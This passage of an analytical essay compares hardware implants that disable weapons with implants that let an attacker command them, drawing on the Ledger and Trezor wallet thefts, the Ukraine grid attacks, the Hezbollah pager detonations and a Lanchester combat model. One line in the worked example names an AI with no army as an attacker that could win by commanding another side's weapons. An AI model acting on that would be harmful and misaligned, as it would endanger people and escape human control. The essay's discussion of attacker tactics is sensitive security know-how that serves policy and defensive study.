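Outside estimates of the losses range from about $86 million to $102 million. The highest is from the analytics firm Bitquery, which counted 335 drained wallets. Ledger has not confirmed any total. The company blames a "highly organized criminal group", according to *Crypto devices built to foil hackers may have come with spies inside* (Ghosh, Melin and colleagues, 2026). The culprits were still unidentified at the end of November.

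The thieves seem to have waited before using the phrases. More than eight in ten of the drained wallets that Bitquery traced had first received money in June or later, so the thieves may have held some phrases for up to four months. Help Net Security suggests that this let them collect phrases quietly and then use them all at once. They may not have chosen the timing freely, though. *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?* (Zetter, 2026) reports that the hardware specialist Joe Grand had found similar implants and warned Ledger in March. Grand thinks wider publicity may have hurried the thefts, according to EconoTimes' *Trezor Identifies Implants in Three Safe 5 Devices* (2026).

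Ledger's competitor Trezor later confirmed implants in three of its own wallets, all from the Malaysian reseller that had sold many of the tampered Ledgers. Clubic's *Des circuits espions découverts dans des portefeuilles crypto Trezor* reports that if the mobile connection failed, these implants stored the phrase and kept trying to send it until it went through. By 12 November, none of the three owners had reported a theft.

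Trezor found a way to disable the implants without opening the wallets. The implants began recording only when they detected a particular sequence of commands to the screen, so Trezor issued an update that changed the order of the commands, according to Protos' *Trezor cuts reseller network by 80% after finding more spy implants*. New software can therefore sometimes defeat a hardware implant, provided the defender has found one and worked out its trigger. The update could not help owners whose phrases the thieves already had.

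Ledger and Trezor describe implants that sent out recovery phrases, but they don't mention the implants receiving orders. By that description, these are one-shot implants that also report back, because their designers fixed the one thing they do. Once the thieves had the phrases, they could choose when to steal and from whom without needing the implants any more. The military equivalent might be an implant that leaks the keys to a drone's radio link. An attacker in range could use those keys to command the drone over its ordinary link, even though the implant had never accepted an order.

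The stolen phrase is a very short message. Each word comes from a standard list of 2,048, which takes 11 bits, so the whole phrase takes

24 × 11 = 264 bits,

a little over half of what ten waypoints for a drone would need. It is also just as useful to a thief if it arrives a day late, which is rarely true of orders to a weapon in flight.

An older kind of implant allowed the same theft without a link. Grand found it in two discontinued Trezor models, according to *Trezor Wallets Also Compromised with Implants* (Zetter, 2026). These wallets gave each owner one of about a dozen phrases that the attackers had chosen in advance, instead of a random one. The attackers then only had to wait for money to appear. This would work badly on a large scale, however. If 335 owners had shared 12 phrases, about 28 people would have had each one, and they would have seen one another's money. An implant that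 reports back avoids this problem because every owner can have a different phrase.

A hardware wallet has no internet connection for an implant to use, so the thieves had to supply their own mobile connection. This worked because people set up their wallets in places with mobile coverage. A weapon in a bunker or a steel hull may have no coverage.

### Two attacks on Ukraine's power grid

Attackers operated machinery in Ukraine to cut off electricity in December 2015 and again in December 2016. Both attacks were software intrusions that didn't rely on an implant placed in the equipment before delivery.

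The fullest account of the first is SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by a security training institute and the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing information about threats. The intruders entered the office networks of three regional electricity companies through infected email attachments. They stole passwords and used them to reach the networks that run the grid, where they may have spent six months or more learning how those networks worked. Then they attacked all three companies within half an hour, causing outages by remotely operating the companies' own control software to disconnect substations. The malware that investigators found had no components capable of causing the outages, although some reports blamed malware for them.

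The intruders also tried to slow the repairs. They wiped computers, scheduled a shutdown of backup power supplies, and flooded a call centre so that customers could not report outages. They also overwrote the firmware of some of the devices that link substations to the control rooms, which permanently disabled those devices. The intruders therefore used continuing control to turn the power off and one-time sabotage to help keep it off. If their own commands passed through the disabled devices, the sabotage would have ended their control too.

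In 2016 malware did the switching at one substation near Kyiv, shortly before midnight. *CRASHOVERRIDE*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, describes the malware as built specifically to disrupt grids and designed for reuse in other countries. According to Slowik (2018), a Dragos analyst, no earlier attack on a grid had used malware to cause the outage itself "semi-autonomously".

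| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 23 December | 17 December |
| How the attackers cut the power | By hand, through the operators' software | With malware that followed a preset sequence |
| Target | Three regional distribution companies | One transmission substation |
| Scale | About 225,000 customers | About 200 megawatts, a fifth of Kyiv's consumption |
| Duration | Several hours, up to six in places | About an hour |

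The figures for the scale and duration of the 2016 outage come from OT Security Notes (2026), which is less authoritative than the other sources. They are consistent with Slowik's timeline, in which the utility began restoring power within 30 minutes.

Both times, the utilities recovered by switching to manual operation, which an intruder on the computer network cannot easily disrupt. SANS and E-ISAC rated the 2015 attack's effect on Ukraine's power system as low, though the three companies had to run their grids under constraints for some time afterwards.

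The 2016 attackers also failed to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it, because the tool their malware included for this did not work. Dragos later concluded that they meant the blackout only as a first step towards an attack on the grid's protection. According to SecurityWeek, Slowik believes they wanted wider outages and physical destruction. This inference about their motives is based on a piece of failed code, but it is plausible, since disabling the relays would not have cut off anyone's power by itself.

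Two cases are too few to show that people at the controls do better than a preset program, even though the 2015 attack reached more places and lasted longer. The two attacks also differed in their targets and probably in their aims. Still, people at the controls had the clear advantage of being able to adapt. The 2015 intruders adjusted their tactics to each company, while the designers of the 2016 malware had to build their knowledge of the equipment into it beforehand. An operator who saw that the relays were still responding could have tried something else. Both methods took a lot of work. In 2015, months of preparation produced power cuts of a few hours, which fits the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer's theory that such operations trade off speed, intensity and control.

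### Syria's radar and Iran's captured drone

People often cite two older stories as proof that attackers can take over military equipment. The first is the Israeli air raid on Syria in September 2007. Israel officially acknowledged the raid in 2018, but people disagree about how the aircraft got past Syria's air defences.

Adee retold a theory from bloggers that the radar's processors contained a kill switch. That autumn, the trade magazine Aviation Week reported a different explanation from people in the American aerospace industry and retired officers. They thought Israel had broken into the air-defence network with something like Suter, an American airborne system. Suter reportedly lets its users see what enemy radars detect, and even take over as the network's administrator and point sensors away from approaching aircraft. The magazine also reported that Israel had struck a radar site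 near the Turkish border with what appeared to be bombs and electronic attack. More conventional methods may therefore explain at least part of the failure.

The kill switch and the network intrusion both remain unconfirmed. The switch could only have blocked the radar, while the intrusion would have given Israel far more control but would not have used an implant. Neither would therefore be a case of someone commanding a weapon through hidden hardware.

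The second story concerns the RQ-170, a stealthy, unarmed American reconnaissance drone. In December 2011 Iran showed one on television, apparently largely intact, and President Obama asked for it back. Iran certainly had the drone, but it is far from clear how Iran got it. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the control link, which left the drone on autopilot, and then sent it false satellite positions so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction.

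The drone's condition is weak evidence for Iran's version, because a drone that loses contact may also come down fairly gently on its own. Shepard and colleagues doubted Iran's account. If it is true, Iran had something close to real control, since it chose where the drone landed. But it would have done so with signals from outside the drone, and not even the Iranian engineer claimed there was an implant on board.

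No known public case shows an attacker commanding a weapon through a hardware implant. The closest is the NSA's use of implants in network equipment for spying. The lack of cases is slightly better evidence of absence here than it was for dormant Trojans, because a weapon that attacked its own side would have witnesses. It is still not strong evidence, since a drone diverted by an attacker may look just like one lost to jamming.

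### Why attackers use the operator's own controls

The 2015 intruders controlled the grid through the software its operators used every day, and the testers in GAO's review took over the operators' terminals in one weapon system. This approach spares the intruder from working out the right command for each machine, because the operator's software already translates clicks into commands. The equipment is set up to accept commands from this source, and the screen shows whether they worked. An implant deep inside the machine has none of these advantages unless its designer builds them in or finds a path to them.

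A control room also gives attackers access to many machines at once. At one of the three Ukrainian companies, the attackers disconnected seven substations at 110 kilovolts and 23 at 35 kilovolts. To do the same with hardware implants, they would probably have needed at least one in each of the 30 substations, all with working links. They would have had to place the implants before they knew how the company ran its network, whereas intruders on the network could study it first and change their plans. Intruders could also start from another country by sending an email.

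This pattern may partly reflect what investigators look for. Security companies routinely examine computers after an intrusion and publish the results, but hardly anyone takes apart a circuit breaker or a drone to look for an extra chip. Even if hardware implants turned out to be common, attacking through the operator's controls would still have advantages, and these apply to weapons as well. An attacker who wanted to command a fleet of drones would usually do better to break into the ground station than to plant something in every drone.

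Hardware implants are more attractive when there is no network to break into. The thieves had no network through which to reach the wallets, and the NSA used interception for networks that it found hard to enter from outside. A missile disconnected in storage can't be reached through a network either, and it also has no operator's screen or data link for an attacker to use. An implant there would need its own link and would have to work the missile's controls by itself, so an attacker would be much more likely to choose a fixed act of sabotage.

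## Why disabling weapons is worth less than commanding them

Disabling a weapon leaves the defender with one fewer. Commanding it also gives the attacker one more, so the balance between them changes by two weapons instead of one.

Counting weapons understates the difference, because armies do more than destroy each other. They also hold ground, guard prisoners and enforce orders, and a disabled weapon can't help either side do any of that. An attacker who disabled every weapon in a country would still have to send in forces to take control, while one who commanded those weapons would already have some forces there. Their usefulness would depend on the type of weapon, since a hijacked drone can threaten a crowd but can't search a building or lock up a prisoner.

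### A worked example

Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat, gives a rough idea of how much this matters in a battle. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised it during the First World War. The numbers below are illustrative and do not predict how any real army would fare.

Suppose an attacker with *A* weapons fights a defender with *D* weapons. Every weapon can fire at the enemy, and each destroys enemy weapons at the same steady rate, *k* per hour. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemy weapons are firing at it, so the attacker loses *kD* weapons an hour and the defender loses *kA*.

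The squares of the two numbers reveal who wins. When *A* shrinks at the rate *kD*, its square shrinks at the rate 2*A* × *kD*. The defender's square shrinks at 2*D* × *kA*, which is the same. The difference between the squares therefore stays constant throughout the battle. The larger force wins, and once it has destroyed the smaller one it still has

√(larger² − smaller²)

weapons left.

Numbers matter a great deal in this model. In an example from *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005), a force half the size of its enemy loses even though its units are three times as effective, because doubling the numbers quadruples a force's fighting strength while tripling the effectiveness only triples it.

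Now suppose that the attacker sets off hidden implants just before the battle. If they disable a fraction *d* of the defender's weapons, the defender has (1 − *d*)*D* left. The attacker wins if *A* is larger than that, which means

*d* > 1 − *A*/*D*.

If the implants instead give the attacker command of a fraction *c*, the defender again has (1 − *c*)*D* left, but the attacker now has *A* + *cD*. The attacker wins if

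*c* > (1 − *A*/*D*)/2.

The attacker therefore needs to command only half as many weapons as they would need to disable. The table shows the results for a defender with 1,000 weapons.

| Attacker's own weapons | Share to disable | Share to command | Result of disabling 60% | Result of commanding 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cannot win | Over 50% | Defender keeps 400, with no enemy to fight | Attacker wins with about 447 left |
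| 300 | Over 70% | Over 35% | Defender wins with about 265 left | Attacker wins with about 806 left |
| 500 | Over 50% | Over 25% | Attacker wins with 300 left | Attacker wins with about 1,025 left |
| 800 | Over 20% | Over 10% | Attacker wins with about 693 left | Attacker wins with about 1,342 left |

The top row matters most for an attacker with no army, whether that is a small group or an AI. If the attacker disables 60 percent of its opponent's 1,000 weapons, the opponent still has 400 and the attacker has none. Disabling all 1,000 would leave neither side with any. If the attacker instead commands 60 percent, it has 600 weapons against 400, and √(600² − 400²) ≈ 447 of its weapons survive the fight.

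An attacker with 500 weapons, by contrast, can win by disabling 60 percent of the defender's weapons. That leaves 400 defenders, whom the attacker beats with √(500² − 400²) = 300 weapons left. Commanding the same share would be better still, but this attacker doesn't need to do so to win. A state that already has a large army could therefore reasonably settle for one-shot implants, which require much less from their hosts.

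The attacker could also combine the two methods, disabling some weapons and commanding others. The condition for winning is then

2*c* + *d* > 1 − *A*/*D*.

An attacker with no army who commanded 30 percent of 1,000 weapons and disabled another 50 percent would have 300 against 200 and would win with about 224 left. The attacker therefore needs to command half the weapons only if the rest still work.

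### How far to trust the numbers

According to *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), the square law applies only when both forces are exposed to each other and can aim directly at their targets, and neither receives reinforcements. The worked example also assumes that all the implants work at the same moment and that the commanded weapons fight as well for the attacker as they did for their owner.

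Other kinds of fighting follow a linear law, in which the number of survivors on the winning side equals the difference between the two forces. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies linear laws to ancient hand-to-hand combat and modern indirect fire, such as shelling. Under a linear law, the attacker who commands 600 weapons against 400 would finish with 200 instead of 447.

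Real battles don't fit the square law very well. MacKay expects this, because hardly anyone could collect accurate figures during the constant, tactically blind slaughter that the model describes. Good data are more likely to come from a series of small engagements. In one analysis MacKay cites, which covers a range of battles, the pattern of losses would leave the same attacker with only about 81 weapons.

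The survivor counts are therefore unreliable, but the thresholds are less so. With weapons of equal quality, the larger force wins under all of these laws, so the attacker still needs to command only half as many weapons as they would need to disable.

Quality is a more serious problem, because commanded weapons may well fight badly. Suppose the attacker's 600 weapons are only half as effective as the defender's remaining 400. Under the square law, the attacker still wins, but with 200 weapons left. If the effectiveness of the attacker's weapons falls below about 44 percent of that of the defender's, the attacker loses.

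### Repair and the need for follow-up

The model also leaves out what happens before and after the battle. In the example with 500 attackers and 600 disabled weapons, the attacker has only 100 more working weapons than the defender. If the defender can repair more than 100 weapons before the fighting starts, the attacker loses.

The timing of the repairs matters as much as their number. Suppose the defender gets 200 weapons working again. If they return before the battle, the defender has 600 against 500 and wins with about 332 left. If they return after the attacker has beaten the first 400, they face the attacker's 300 survivors alone, and the attacker wins with about 224 left. In the second case the implants have divided the defender's forces, which is a severe disadvantage under the square law. In MacKay's version, a smaller force that would lose to an undivided enemy wins if it can fight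 the enemy's two halves one after the other.

Even a brief outage can therefore be valuable to an attacker who is ready to exploit it. The political scientist Erik Gartzke makes this argument about internet attacks in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013). He accepts that intruders could shut down power grids or military communications, but expects the victims to repair most of the damage quickly. He calls such an attack a "soft kill", which is useful only if the attacker follows it with force or finds another way to weaken the enemy permanently. He compares it to First World War artillery barrages, which cleared trenches but still needed infantry to break through.

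Gartzke's main example is Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Japan hoped to weaken the US fleet long enough to seize oil fields in South-East Asia and fortify its gains. He imagines that the Japanese aircraft had carried "delay bombs" that disabled ships for hours, days or possibly weeks. Japan would still have started a war with the United States, but the US fleet would soon have been ready to fight it. The raid would then have made sense only as the opening of an invasion of the US mainland, which Japan never seriously planned.

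Gartzke concludes that such attacks favour countries that are already strong, because they have the forces to follow up. The formula for disabling gives the same result. Against an opponent with 1,000 weapons, an attacker with 800 needs to disable just over a fifth of the opponent's weapons, while an attacker with 100 needs to disable more than nine-tenths.

The argument is weaker for implants than for internet attacks in one respect. Gartzke assumes the damage is temporary, partly because internet attacks don't devastate armoured columns. An implant that burned out a vital part in every tank might come close to doing so. The owner would have to wait for new parts, and parts from the same supplier might contain the same implant.

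Gartzke's argument also concerns disruption, not an attacker who takes control of the enemy's weapons. The Belfer Center's *Making Sense of Cyberwar*, a policy brief based on the article, says the real issue is whether attackers can convert virtual harm into tangible benefits for themselves. Taking command of a weapon does this directly, at least for as long as the attacker can keep it. His reassurance about weak attackers therefore doesn't apply to one who can command a large share of a strong country's forces.

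### What an attacker loses by using an implant

Surprise helps an attacker only for a while. Once the first implant goes off, the defender knows the attack is possible and can look for the same part in other weapons. After the pagers exploded in Lebanon in 2024, for instance, anyone with another of the same model had good reason to get rid of it.

If implants are identical, a defender who works out how one is triggered may be able to block the rest with a single change, as the wallet maker Trezor did when it altered the order of its screen commands. An attacker therefore has a strong reason to set them all off at once, or to plant several different kinds so that finding one doesn't reveal the others.

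Gartzke calls internet attacks "use and lose" capabilities and argues that this makes them poor tools for threats as well as for war. If an attacker says it can disable an enemy's radios, the enemy may think the attacker is bluffing. Disabling some radios to prove the claim gives the enemy a chance to fix the rest. He contrasts this with stealth aircraft, which the United States could reveal without losing much because other countries were slow to develop countermeasures.

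Implants are probably somewhere in between. A defender can fix a firmware flaw fairly quickly once it is found, but replacing a chip in thousands of weapons could take years. If the defender took the weapons out of service during that time, the attacker would benefit without setting off another implant.

Interactive implants also lose their secrecy if the attacker uses them openly. But the attacker can use one quietly first, perhaps to send a single drone off course in a way that looks like jamming. A one-shot implant that destroys its host leaves wreckage for the defender to examine.

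### What commanded weapons need

A disabled weapon stays disabled until somebody repairs it, without further effort from the attacker, while a commanded weapon has to keep working, which most weapons can't do for long by themselves. A drone needs fuel or a charged battery. Guns and launchers run out of ammunition, and many still need people to reload them. A tank's crew has no reason to help the attacker.

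MacKay's paper includes a simple model in which the effectiveness of each fighting unit is proportional to the number of support units behind it. An army is then strongest with half its units in support roles, and an army with no support can't fight at all. By that assumption, 600 commanded weapons without mechanics, fuel trucks or ammunition would be useless. This is too pessimistic for weapons that carry everything they need for one mission, such as missiles and one-way attack drones. The attacker has to control them only until they hit something.

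The owner could also cut the weapons off by refusing to refuel them, blocking the link that carries the attacker's orders, or shutting down a communications service they depend on, much as the operator of the Starlink satellite network can refuse service to terminals in the field. The owner knows where the weapons are based and what can destroy them.

In the worked example, cutting off 200 of the 600 commanded weapons would leave the two sides equal. If 300 were cut off, the defender would win with about 265 weapons left. The attacker's advantage is therefore likely to be greatest in the first hours. An attacker with no army might win the battle and then find that the surviving weapons are out of ammunition and cannot be refueled.

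A defender can also prepare for this. *Subverting Skynet* (2022), a conference paper on autonomous weapons that an enemy might turn against their makers, suggests keeping human forces strong enough to defeat those weapons. In the worked example, this means ensuring that an attacker could command less than half of the weapons, if the attacker has no other forces and cannot disable the rest. Buying several models from different suppliers might have the same effect, provided the models don't share a compromised part. The paper acknowledges that holding back human forces gives up some of the advantages of autonomous weapons.

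### Speed, intensity and control

So far, the comparison has assumed that an attacker could command as many weapons as they could disable. That is doubtful, and Lennart Maschmeyer's theory of covert sabotage helps explain why. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), argues that hacking resembles older kinds of subversion, such as planting a spy in a factory. Both depend on secretly exploiting somebody else's system, so both involve a trade-off between three things:

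- speed, measured from the start of an operation until it takes effect;
- intensity, which combines the severity of the effect on each target with the number of targets;
- control over the system and over what happens as a result.

Hackers need time to learn how a system works, and if they hurry, they make mistakes or get caught. Attacking more systems also raises the risk that a victim will notice. More careful preparation reduces these risks but takes longer. The Stuxnet malware, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, took five years to develop. Maschmeyer concludes that attackers can maximise at most two of speed, strength of effect and control, and that such operations usually turn out too slow, too weak or too unreliable to achieve much.

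The risk from scale is easy to illustrate for implants. Suppose that an attacker plants 600 identical ones, and that the defender has a 0.1 percent chance of finding each one in any given year. If the chances are independent, the probability that all of them stay hidden for five years is

0.999<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 0.05.

Finding one could be enough to expose them all.

Maschmeyer tested the theory on five attacks on Ukraine, including the two power cuts described earlier.

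| Attack | Preparation | Intensity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Severe, but few targets | Victims restored service within 20 hours, before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Severe and widespread | Victims restored power within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Potentially the most severe | Partly failed; power returned within 75 minutes |
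| NotPetya malware, 2017 | 6 months | The most widespread | Destroyed data far beyond the intended targets |
| BadRabbit malware, 2017 | 12 months | Mild, with few targets | Spread as intended |

Only NotPetya had a measurable effect on the balance of power, by reducing Ukraine's economic output. Maschmeyer, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, distinguishes this effect from strategic value. NotPetya's uncontrolled spread led several Western countries to impose sanctions on Russia, and the sanctions reduced whatever Russia had gained.

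The 2016 attack is an example of limited control. Its tool for disabling the protective relays failed because the designers, after 31 months of work, had not noticed that the equipment reversed the network addresses in its commands.

Five attacks are a fairly small test, particularly since investigators attribute four of them to the same group of hackers. Some of the ratings also depend on judgement. Maschmeyer rates the 2016 attack as more intense than the 2015 attack because of the damage it could have done, although the actual power cut was less serious. The theory is still useful for implants, because they depend on secrecy and on knowledge of another party's machine. It implies that an attacker who wants to control a weapon as well as disable it will need more preparation or have to settle for fewer weapons.

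### Healey's objection and Maschmeyer's reply

In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), Jason Healey, who studies cyber conflict at Columbia University, accepts that the trade-off exists but thinks Maschmeyer draws too much from it. All military operations have to balance speed, intensity and control, a problem that the commanders who sent American bombers over Germany in the Second World War would have recognised. The trade-off alone therefore can't prove that hacking is a poor weapon. Healey also suggests adding secrecy as a fourth variable, since some attackers take great care to stay hidden and others make little effort.

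Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replies that ordinary weapons don't depend on secrecy in the same way. A bomb is just as destructive if the enemy knows it is coming. Its owner also keeps control of it unless the enemy takes it by force ("You own the weapon, you control it"), whereas hackers can lose control as soon as the victim discovers them. He regards secrecy as a precondition for subversion, not another variable to trade off.

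His point about ownership is a good reason to expect an attacker's hold on commanded weapons to be fragile. The attacker has to keep the command channel open, while the owner can change the software, cut the power or close the link. But an implant also undermines the rule that whoever owns a weapon controls it. Regaining control of a tank that is shooting at its repair crew is also much harder than removing malware from an office computer, and the owner may have to use force to do it.

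Healey argues that Maschmeyer pays too little attention to attacks that reach thousands of victims at once. For example, when Russian intelligence compromised software made by SolarWinds, it gained access to 18,000 organisations and exploited more than a hundred of them. Attacks can spread this widely because so many computers have the same weaknesses. Healey's objection is stronger for implants because an army's drones may be even more alike, so one compromised part could give an attacker access to the whole fleet.

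Maschmeyer answers that larger attacks are harder to control and less clearly benefit the attacker. This is convincing for malware that copies itself, as NotPetya did. A hardware implant doesn't spread, so its designer can limit it to one model of weapon. It may still reach unintended targets if the manufacturer exports that weapon to the attacker's allies, or if the compromised chip is also used in civilian equipment. But Healey probably has the better argument for a simple disabling implant aimed at a single fleet.

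Healey and Maschmeyer also disagree about what happens in a major war. Healey notes that states may have held back so far and could take greater risks when more is at stake. He cites Nitro Zeus, an American plan to disrupt Iran's air defences at the start of a larger attack. Gartzke thought this combination of disruption and force could be worthwhile. Maschmeyer replies that the United States never carried out the plan, so nobody knows how much of it would have worked. He expects hacking to become less attractive as a goal becomes more urgent and important.

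Both men discuss attacks that mostly disrupt their targets, and neither compares the number of weapons an attacker could disable with the number it could command. That ratio could decide which kind of implant is worth more. In the worked example, commanding one weapon is worth as much as disabling two. Suppose that an attacker with 500 weapons could disable 60 percent of the defender's 1,000 but could command only 20 percent. The attacker would win the battle with 300 weapons left if it disabled them, but if it commanded them it would have 700 against 800 and lose. An attacker with no army of its own would lose in both cases.

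## What attackers gained from disabling equipment in war

Three times since 2022, somebody has disabled thousands of communication devices at once during a war. Russian hackers knocked out satellite modems as Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Israel set off explosives hidden in pagers and radios in Lebanon in September 2024. In February 2026 the American company SpaceX cut Russian troops off from Starlink, its satellite internet service. Only the pagers and radios contained implants, but in all three cases one side lost equipment without the other gaining control of it.

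### Explosives in pagers and radios

Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed party and militia in Lebanon, bought the radios for its front-line troops. Ynet's *The senior Hezbollah official's 4 mistresses*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that a Japanese company stopped making a popular handheld radio in 2014. After learning that Hezbollah wanted that model, Israeli intelligence made copies containing explosives and sold them through shell companies. The first arrived in 2015, and Hezbollah eventually received more than 15,000.

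The pagers came later, when Hezbollah was giving up smartphones because Israel could hack them. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, designed the pagers and had them assembled in Israel, according to The Washington Post (2024). They carried the brand of a Taiwanese company that knew nothing about the plan. The saleswoman did not know whom she was working for either, according to CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*, which is based on interviews with two retired Mossad agents. The first 500 pagers reached Lebanon a few weeks before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Arab News reports. By September 2024 Hezbollah had about 5,000 in use.

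Mossad controlled the manufacturing of the pagers, so it had the same opportunities as the maker of a train or a router and did not have to slip a part into somebody else's product. Israeli officials believe that Hezbollah took some of the pagers apart and may have X-rayed them, but it did not find the explosives in time.

The pagers were one-shot implants with a remote trigger. The retired agents said they could not track their owners or collect information. The Post reports that the radios let Israel listen to Hezbollah's communications for nine years before it detonated them. CBS News describes the radios as dormant for ten years, but that may refer only to the explosives. If the Post is right, Israel also lost a source of intelligence when it blew up the radios.

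At 3:30 p.m. on 17 September, thousands of pagers in Lebanon and Syria received a signal and displayed a message. Some exploded when their users tried to read it, and the rest went off by remote command less than a minute later. Hundreds of radios exploded the next day.

In early counts from USIP's *Israeli Cyberattacks Cripple Hezbollah*, the pagers killed at least 12 people and injured almost 3,000, and the radios killed at least 25 and injured 608. A year later, The New Arab's *One year after deadly pager blasts, Hezbollah still reeling* reported a total of at least 42 dead and over 3,500 wounded. The Lebanese government counted at least 12 civilians among the dead, and two children died in the first attack.

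Hezbollah acknowledges that most of the people killed and wounded in the pager attack were its fighters or other personnel, according to PBS's *Survivors of Israel's pager attack on Hezbollah last year struggle to recover*. Hezbollah will not say how many civilians were hurt, but says most of them were relatives of its members or worked in institutions linked to it, including hospitals. United Nations and human rights reports called the attack indiscriminate and said it may have broken international law.

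An Israeli television station claimed that the operators had set off each pager individually, knowing where its owner was and whether anyone else was nearby. Lin (2024), in *Reflections on the Lebanon Pager Attack*, finds this hard to believe. Each pager would have had to broadcast its position continuously, which could have exposed the operation, and it would have needed a sensor to detect other people. Without this information, an attacker who chooses when to set off thousands of implants can't control who is near them.

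The radios killed more than twice as many people as the pagers but injured far fewer, although Hezbollah had bought about three times as many of them. The pagers injured about six people for every ten in use. The radios injured about 750 people by The New Arab's count, or one for every 21 that Hezbollah had bought. Some of the injured were bystanders, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large. Most of the radios could not injure a fighter because no fighter was carrying them. They were meant for a chest pocket on a combat vest, so fighters wore them mainly in battle. David Barnea, the head of Mossad, said that most were in warehouses when they exploded, according to This Is Beirut's *Mossad Chief Reveals Details of Pager Attack Against Hezbollah*.

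### The choice of moment

Fabian reports in *IDF says it helped plan exploding pager operation* that the Israeli army had asked Mossad to hold the pagers back until the main front moved from Gaza to Lebanon. Yoav Gallant, the defence minister at the time, thinks Israel waited too long. In L'Orient Today's *Gallant reveals rejected plan for large-scale attack against Hezbollah*, he describes a plan to strike on 11 October 2023, which would have included killing 12,000 to 15,000 fighters with the devices in their vests.

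Barnea replies that Israel detonated ten times as many pagers in 2024 as it had in place when the war began, and twice as many radios. If that is right, at most about 8,000 radios could have exploded in October 2023, so Gallant's figure looks too high. But Gallant has a point about the vests. The Jerusalem Post notes that the radios could in theory kill more fighters, but only if the right military circumstances all occurred at once. Hezbollah would have been closer to those circumstances if it had mobilised for war than with its radios in storage.

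In the end, Israel had little choice. A Hezbollah technician had already begun to suspect the radios, and Israel had killed the technician in an air strike. On 11 September 2024, Israel learned that some of the devices had gone to Iran for inspection, according to The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised*. Five days later, security chiefs told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu to "use it or lose it". American intelligence officials concluded that Israel had acted in a hurry. They thought so partly because the man who ran one of the shell companies was at a conference in Boston and was surprised to hear he was in danger.

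A remote trigger is supposed to let the attacker wait for the best moment, but the attacker can wait only while the implant stays secret. Israel was fortunate that suspicions about the pagers arose just as it was moving forces north. If they had arisen six months earlier, Israel might have had to set off the pagers with most of its army still in Gaza.

Israel could not repeat the pager attack. "We can't use the pagers again because we already did that," one of the retired agents told CBS News. According to *From pager attacks to buffer zones* (Shehadeh, 2026), Israel said in September 2026 that its agencies were preparing similar operations. These would presumably need a different device and a new way to sell it.

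### How much of Hezbollah's defeat the pagers explain

Reuters' *Hezbollah uses flexible command and tunnels to sustain operations, sources say* cites a Hezbollah official who said that injuries from the devices had put 1,500 fighters out of action. Ynet's *Thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah members exploded simultaneously* gives an estimate of 40,000 to 50,000 for the group's strength, so this was 3 or 4 percent of its members. The official may have understated the losses. The Post's sources say that as many as 3,000 members were killed or maimed, but most of them worked behind the lines. In the Lanchester example, neither loss would decide a battle unless the two sides were already almost equal.

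The confusion probably mattered more than the number of casualties. USIP reported that the attacks seriously degraded Hezbollah's ability to reach its fighters while Israel was massing forces near the border. Reuters' sources said a flexible chain of command had kept the group operating. Both can be true, since an organisation can keep fighting while its orders travel more slowly.

Israel used the interval to attack. Over the following days its air force hit thousands of targets, and the army says the strikes destroyed most of Hezbollah's rockets and drones. On 27 September it killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, by bombing his bunker. Ground troops then entered Lebanon, and the two sides agreed a ceasefire in late November. The air strikes killed more than 1,000 people, many of them civilians, according to CBS News.

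Israel had prepared most of this separately from the pagers. Its files covered just under 200 Hezbollah targets in 2006 and about 30,000 by September 2024. Its intelligence and air force staff had held about 40 war games on killing the group's leaders, and Mossad had known for years where Nasrallah was. According to USIP, Israel had already been linked to the deaths of at least 48 senior commanders before the first pager exploded.

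The men who led the Mossad and the army disagree about how much credit the pagers deserve, and each gives most of the credit to his own organisation. Barnea, the Mossad head, draws "a clear line" from the pagers to Nasrallah's death and the ceasefire, according to Eichner's *Mossad head speaks for first time about Hezbollah pager operation*. Herzi Halevi, then head of the army, had told a planning meeting, "You can't win wars with toys", according to Israel Hayom's *You can't win wars with toys* (2025). People close to Halevi later said that he had supported the operation at the right time and in coordination with other military action.

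Halevi is right about the physical damage, because bombs destroyed the rockets and killed Nasrallah. However, the Post reports that the pagers' success convinced Israeli leaders that they could dismantle Hezbollah, and emboldened them to kill Nasrallah after years of holding back. If so, the pagers contributed more to Israel's decision to launch the campaign than to its military success.

In other explanations, the pagers matter less. Saab, in *Why Hezbollah Fell*, blames the group's overconfidence and its dependence on Iran, which led it into a limited war of attrition it could not sustain. According to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons From Israel's Operation to Dismantle Hezbollah*, armed groups usually recover from losing their senior leaders, but Hezbollah lost several layers of leadership. Bombing caused more of that loss than the pagers did.

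Hezbollah rebuilt with Iranian money and attacked Israel again in March 2026. Ynet's *Hezbollah's resilience exposes the limits of Israel's military strategy*, written during that war, reports that Hezbollah fought better than even the Israeli military had expected. A former security official told Ynet that the pagers were only one part of a broader strategy and that it was an illusion to hope for another such blow. The fighting eased after a ceasefire on 20 June, but by September Lebanon had counted more than 4,300 people killed in the war, according to Enikos' *Χεζμπολάχ*, a Greek news report.

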